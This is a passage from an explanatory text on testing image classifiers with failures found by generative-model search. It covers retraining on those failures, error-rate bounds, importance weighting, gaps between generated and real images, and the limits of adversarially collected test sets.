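4. Cluster the repair failures and keep one whole cluster out of training. It will show whether the repair extends to a kind of failure that the classifier has not practised on.
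5. Retrain in three ways, with several random starts each: on the original data alone, with added generated images from an ordinary, unsearched batch, and with the same number of confirmed failures.
6. Compare the three on the real images, the test failures, the withheld cluster and some generated images that the original classifier got right.
7. Search again for failures of the retrained classifier, with new seeds and the same budget, and if possible with a second decoder too.

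Suppose the test group contains 40 confirmed failures, all of which the original classifier gets wrong. A classifier retrained on the original data gets 24 right, one retrained with ordinary generated images gets 26, and one retrained with the repair failures gets 34. The gain from using the repair failures is therefore about eight images, the difference between 34 and 26. Even that gain may not be worthwhile if accuracy on the real images has fallen.

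The last step guards against a repair that works only in the regions the first search covered. It needs a new round of human labelling, since a better classifier's failures are likely to include a larger share of images whose true class has changed. A developer who uses the test failures to choose between versions of the classifier needs a new set for the final measurement, because the old set has become part of the classifier's development.

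## What a small set of realistic failures shows

Suppose a search has produced 18 confirmed failures of a digit classifier, and 11 of them look like ordinary handwriting. An evaluator needs different evidence for each of three claims they might want to make: that the classifier fails on some realistic inputs, that it fails on a certain percentage of them, or, after a search that found nothing, that it has no such failures.

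### One case shows that a failure exists

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) states the requirement most people have in mind, that a classifier should assign every input to the class it belongs to. A single confirmed failure shows that a classifier doesn't meet this requirement, whether the search rendered a hundred images or ten million to find it. A low yield means the search takes more computation, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion.

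A small set of realistic failures supports only a modest claim, since a classifier with 97% accuracy is already known to get some inputs wrong. A failure is more informative when it reveals a kind of mistake that nobody had noticed, but one image can't show that a mistake is part of a pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 136 families of simple questions, each with one original and three close variants. When one of the 12 best models made any errors in a family, they were all on a single question in 61% to 85% of cases, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A mistake on one question was therefore weak evidence of mistakes on its variants.

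To show that a kind of failure exists, an evaluator has to describe it, generate new images that fit the description, and compare error rates. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) did this for an ImageNet classifier in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They generated images of a class with a text-to-image model, used a captioning model to describe the ones the classifier got wrong, and then used those captions as new prompts. For each prompt, they generated images until the classifier had mistaken 20 of them for a particular wrong class.

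| Prompt | Any counted error | Particular error |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard, 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard, 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee, 0.0014% |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence, 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chain-link fence, 1.73% |

The rarest error took 9.1 million images to measure. Each figure in the last column is based on 20 errors, so the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 times the one shown. Chance therefore can't explain a 14-fold increase, let alone the 497-fold increase for flies. The classifier evidently relies on flowers to recognise bees.

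### A failure rate needs a known sampling distribution

Buzhinsky and colleagues define latent generation accuracy as the probability that the classifier assigns a randomly generated image to its intended class, when classes are generated as often as they occur in the real data. One minus this accuracy is an error rate, once people have removed the generator's own mistakes.

Often such a sample contains no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give an empty sample 5% of the time solves

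(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. Getting the bound down to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 draws. Similar arithmetic makes road testing impractical for self-driving cars. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, showing statistically that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

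The draws must be independent, but repeated attempts at one question are not. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would answer a family of four questions four times each without a mistake about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because it repeatedly missed the same few questions. An evaluator therefore learns much less from six tries at each of 544 questions than from 3,264 different questions.

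### Importance weighting

Random sampling wastes most of its draws when failures are rare. An evaluator can instead sample where failures are common and correct for this with importance weighting, which weights each failure by its probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the sampling actually used.

Take the decoder with one latent number z and a classifier that fails whenever z is above 3. For draws centred on 3 instead of 0, the weight of a failure at z is

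e^(−z²/2) ÷ e^(−(z−3)²/2) = e^(4.5 − 3z)

A failure at 3 counts as 0.011 of a failure, one at 3.5 as 0.0025 and one at 4 as 0.00055. A thousand draws give about 500 failures, and their weights add up to about 1.35. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.135%, the true rate under ordinary sampling, whereas the raw count would give 50%. If only the images below 4 are recognisable, the evaluator includes only their weights and gets 0.132%.

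The method is also efficient here. The typical error of the estimate is about 0.008 percentage points, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 220,000 draws to match that accuracy.

But shifted sampling can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose the classifier also fails whenever z is below −3, so that the true rate is 0.27%. Draws centred on 3 land below −3 about once in a billion. The evaluator would almost certainly see none of these failures and report 0.135%, half the true rate, with the same narrow margin of error. With longer latent vectors, the weights can also vary so much that a handful of images may determine the whole estimate. If the sampling shifts each of 100 latent numbers by 0.5, for example, the weights of two quite ordinary draws can differ by a factor of 150.

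An evolutionary search provides no weights. Each candidate depends on how the classifier scored earlier ones, and the search stops when it succeeds, so nobody can work out the probability that it would arrive at a particular image. Its success rate reflects how long it keeps trying, which is why the search by Maryam and colleagues could succeed on nearly every seed that the classifier had got right. Posterior sampling is a partial exception, because Booth and colleagues know the relative probability of any two images in their random walk. They can tell which confident mistakes are more typical than others, but not how common confident mistakes are overall, because they don't know the constant of proportionality.

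An evaluator can use a search and still estimate a failure rate. The search finds a region of failures, and the evaluator then chooses a fixed distribution around that region and takes fresh, weighted draws from it. A share of the draws should come from the ordinary distribution, in case there are failures elsewhere. The estimate excludes the images the search found.

### The generator's probabilities are not the world's

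Perfect weights only recover the failure rate for the generator's own distribution. Wiles and colleagues found that 9 of 100 generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real crayfish. If a classifier got 10% of blue crayfish wrong and 1% of the rest, its error rate would be about 1.8% on the generated images and 1.0% on real crayfish. An evaluator who knows the true share of blue crayfish can correct for this by weighting by colour, but for most differences between generated and real images the true share is unknown.

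Classifiers can fail far more often on real images than on generated ones. The classifier tested by Wiles and colleagues got 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish wrong in real ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93% in generated images. They suggest that the generator produces more conventional pictures. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found the same tendency in a smaller test, where classifiers recognised about 50 hand-picked generated images per method more reliably than matching real ones.

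Other studies found the opposite. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), a standard network had the right answer among its top three guesses for about 83% of real cats and dogs but only 15% of synthetic ones. It mistook many of the synthetic cats for household objects such as chests and umbrellas. These failures may be due more to the pictures than to the network. *What's in Common?* (2025) also found that synthetic images were generally harder for models that answer questions about several scenes. It mentions unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. So an evaluator can't assume that the error rate on generated images is too low or too high.

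Weighting each image by how much more probable it is in the world than in the generator would probably not also fix this, because it only works where real and generated images overlap. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell the two apart with very high confidence, which suggests that they hardly overlap. A generated image outside the overlap has no probability of occurring in the world, so its weight is zero and the calculation can't use it.

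### An unsuccessful search does not show that failures are absent

Wiles and colleagues say their method can demonstrate failures but "cannot prove their absence". One reason is that a classifier can do very well on a generator's images and badly on real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained networks on generated pictures, then tested them on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. With the image model Flux-dev, accuracy was 95.5% on the generated pictures and 19.3% on the real photographs; with Qwen's image model, it was 97.9% and 9.9%. These are extreme cases, because the networks had never seen a real photograph in training. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. Testing that classifier only on generated images would not reveal its poor performance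 on real ones.

A low yield is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either a robust classifier or a weak generator. Against the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the diffusion model of Maryam and colleagues yielded about seven times as many confirmed failures as their GAN. An evaluator who had tried only the GAN might have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

How reassuring an empty search should be depends on how often the same search finds faults that are really there. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a classifier does or doesn't have a certain kind of fault. If the search finds such faults 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 9%. If it finds them 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%. The calculation is

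probability after an empty search = q(1 − s) ÷ [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

where q is the probability beforehand and s is the search's detection rate, assuming it never raises a false alarm. Planted faults like those of Dunn and colleagues give an estimate of s, though probably an optimistic one.

### Whether generated failures recur on real data

A kind of failure matters much more if it also occurs in real inputs. To check for this, Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs from the web for each of four searches: flies, flies on flowers, crayfish, and crayfish in nets. The classifier mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the plain flies. It mistook four of the crayfish in nets for fences, but none of the plain crayfish. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but the combined difference, six errors in 60 photographs against none in 60, is unlikely to be.

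The classifier made the same mistakes on photographs as on the generated images, but more often. Two in 30 is about 7% and four in 30 about 13%, compared with 0.72% and 1.73% on the generated images. Even allowing for such small samples, the real rates were probably above 1.8% and 5%, so the rates on generated images were much too low as estimates for photographs, at least for those that a web search returns.

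The researchers also tried their prompts on two other image generators. With DALL·E 2, the classifier mistook nine of 30 flies on flowers for bees, but none of 30 plain flies. Trying other generators is useful when real examples are scarce, because a failure that recurs across generators is unlikely to come from a quirk of one.

More recent evidence concerns average performance instead of individual failures. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how networks that label every pixel of a street scene score on photographs altered by standard filters and on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the filters predicted the differences between networks perfectly.

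| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 filters | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

These are filters, not decoders. The figures compare whole networks, so they don't show that a network fails on the same scenes in artificial and real snow. Still, the artificial snow was the best predictor in the table even though it looked unlike real snow to people, and the frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. Human raters can judge whether an image could plausibly occur, but that doesn't establish whether it tests what the real condition would test.

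*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* likewise found that, in networks trained only on generated images, errors on generated and real images were correlated. The correlation is encouraging given that a classifier easily told the two kinds of image apart, and according to the paper, the data alone can't explain it.

Research on self-driving cars has studied the question for longer, using simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. They distinguish false confidence, where a simulator is easier than the road and hides failures, from false alarms, where engineers spend time on faults of the simulator. They cite experiments in which failures only partially carried over from simulation to a physical vehicle. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of the main aspects, such as what the sensors perceive, how the car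 behaves and whether it stays safe. They also warn that making a simulator more lifelike doesn't by itself show that its results agree with those of physical tests. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a study that found simulation missed serious real problems but, in some situations, gave results that transferred so reliably that physical testing was unnecessary.

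The check is easy for many classifiers. An evaluator who suspects that open loops cause errors can ask a few dozen people to write 9s with open loops and the same number of ordinary 9s for comparison.

### A few realistic failures or many perturbed ones

FGSM can produce ten thousand failures in the time a latent search takes to produce ten, but the ten can be more informative about the classifier's faults. Pixel attacks work on practically every undefended classifier, whether or not it has an ordinary fault such as misreading open loops. If an attack succeeds in 99% of evaluations of classifiers with that fault and 98% of evaluations of classifiers without it, a success multiplies the odds of the fault by only 1.01. If a latent search finds realistic misread 9s with open loops in 60% of evaluations of faulty classifiers and 10% of evaluations of sound ones, finding them multiplies the odds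 by six.

A classifier's results on pixel perturbations are also a poor guide to its results on realistic inputs. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared five classifiers on each of three image tasks, including some with defences against pixel attacks. The classifiers that best resisted changes to latent vectors tended to have the highest ordinary accuracy, but resistance to pixel attacks showed no such association.

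None of this applies where someone may tamper with the input. A handful of failures can also easily mislead. If 14 of 18 confirmed failures are 9s with open loops, the 95% interval for that share runs from 55% to 91%, and it describes only what this search tends to find. If the decoder often draws open loops but never draws crossed 7s, open loops will dominate the list whatever the classifier's real weaknesses are.

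### Failures chosen against one model

Comparing classifiers on a set of collected failures is usually unfair. Suppose two classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 realistic images wrong, with 60 errors in common. If an evaluator collects all of the first classifier's errors as a test set, the first scores 0% on it and the second 40%, although they are equally good on the full 1,000 images. Collecting the second classifier's errors instead would reverse the scores.

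Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn as a filter, removing the test questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations. On one inference task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The model used as the filter nearly always dropped several places in the ranking, and the order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. The filtered scores were so close together that a difference of a few questions could reorder the models.

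The filtering also kept the questions on which human annotators disagreed most. Some of these may be difficult, but others are ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model can be marked wrong for a defensible answer. Kelly and colleagues had the same problem when they collected questions that models had missed. In an audit, they discarded 115 of 251 families whose original question most people could solve, because of faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task.

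The bias also appears in generated images. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 images that one ResNet-50 misclassified. A second network with the same design and training data, but a different random start, misclassified 78% of them, so about a fifth of the failures depended only on the random start. Networks pretrained on a larger dataset misclassified 39% to 53% of them.

It is fairer to search for each classifier's failures separately, with the same generator and budget, and then test every classifier on the pooled failures. Pooling reduces the bias among the searched classifiers but still favours any classifier that was not searched. A random sample, drawn without searching for failures, is better for simply ranking classifiers. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to build it.

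### Failures go out of date

A recorded failure applies to the model version that produced it, so a list of failures quickly goes out of date when developers replace their models. Kelly and colleagues wrote their original questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the final set correctly on a single try. Sixteen of the 18 models tested had come out after the collection ended.

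That contrast exaggerates the change a little, because the filter was lenient. Five models tried each question four times, and one wrong answer in those 20 tries was enough for the question to pass. If every try had a 95% chance of being correct, and the tries were independent, the question would still have passed 64% of the time. Many of the questions may never have been very hard. The weaknesses also haven't disappeared. The five best models answered all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries for an average of 86% of families, and most of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from misperceiving images.

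Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, had a stricter filter. Its makers rejected any question that the leading models could answer at the time, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains. The first scores, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8% for o1, were therefore low by design and were little evidence of how those models would do on expert questions in general. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported 48.4% for Gemini 3, which is now an old model.

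An evaluator should record the classifier's version and the date with every failure. Rerunning the old failures on a new version shows which ones persist, but only a new search can reveal failures that the update introduced.

### What an evaluation report may claim

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed, realistic failure | This version gets this plausible input wrong | Similar inputs usually fail |
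| More errors on new images of a described kind than on ordinary ones | This kind is harder for the classifier, with this generator | The same error rate will hold in use |
| The same kind of error on real inputs | The weakness is not an artefact of the generator | The generated error rate is correct |
| Failures in a random or weighted sample | A failure rate for this generator, with an interval | A failure rate in use |
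| No failures in n independent draws | A rate below about 3/n for this generator, with 95% confidence | The classifier has no failures |
| No failures in a directed search | This search found none within its budget | The classifier is robust |
| Failures found by searching one classifier | That classifier has these weaknesses | Another classifier that gets them right is better |

Estimating how often a classifier will fail requires a random sample of real inputs from the setting where it will be used, labelled by people. Redwood Research paid contractors to find failures of its injury classifier, but it estimated the failure rate from a random sample of texts, and even that estimate covered only stories completed by one language model.

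An accurate statement about the digit search at the start of this section would be: "Starting from 200 seeds, we found 18 legible digits that version 2.1 misreads, and raters thought 11 of them could be real handwriting. Fourteen of the 18 are 9s with an open loop. We searched for hard cases, so these numbers are not an estimate of how often the classifier will fail." If the evaluator then collects 60 handwritten 9s with open loops and the classifier misreads 12, the report can add an error rate of 20% for such digits, with a 95% interval from 12% to 32%, for writers like those who took part.
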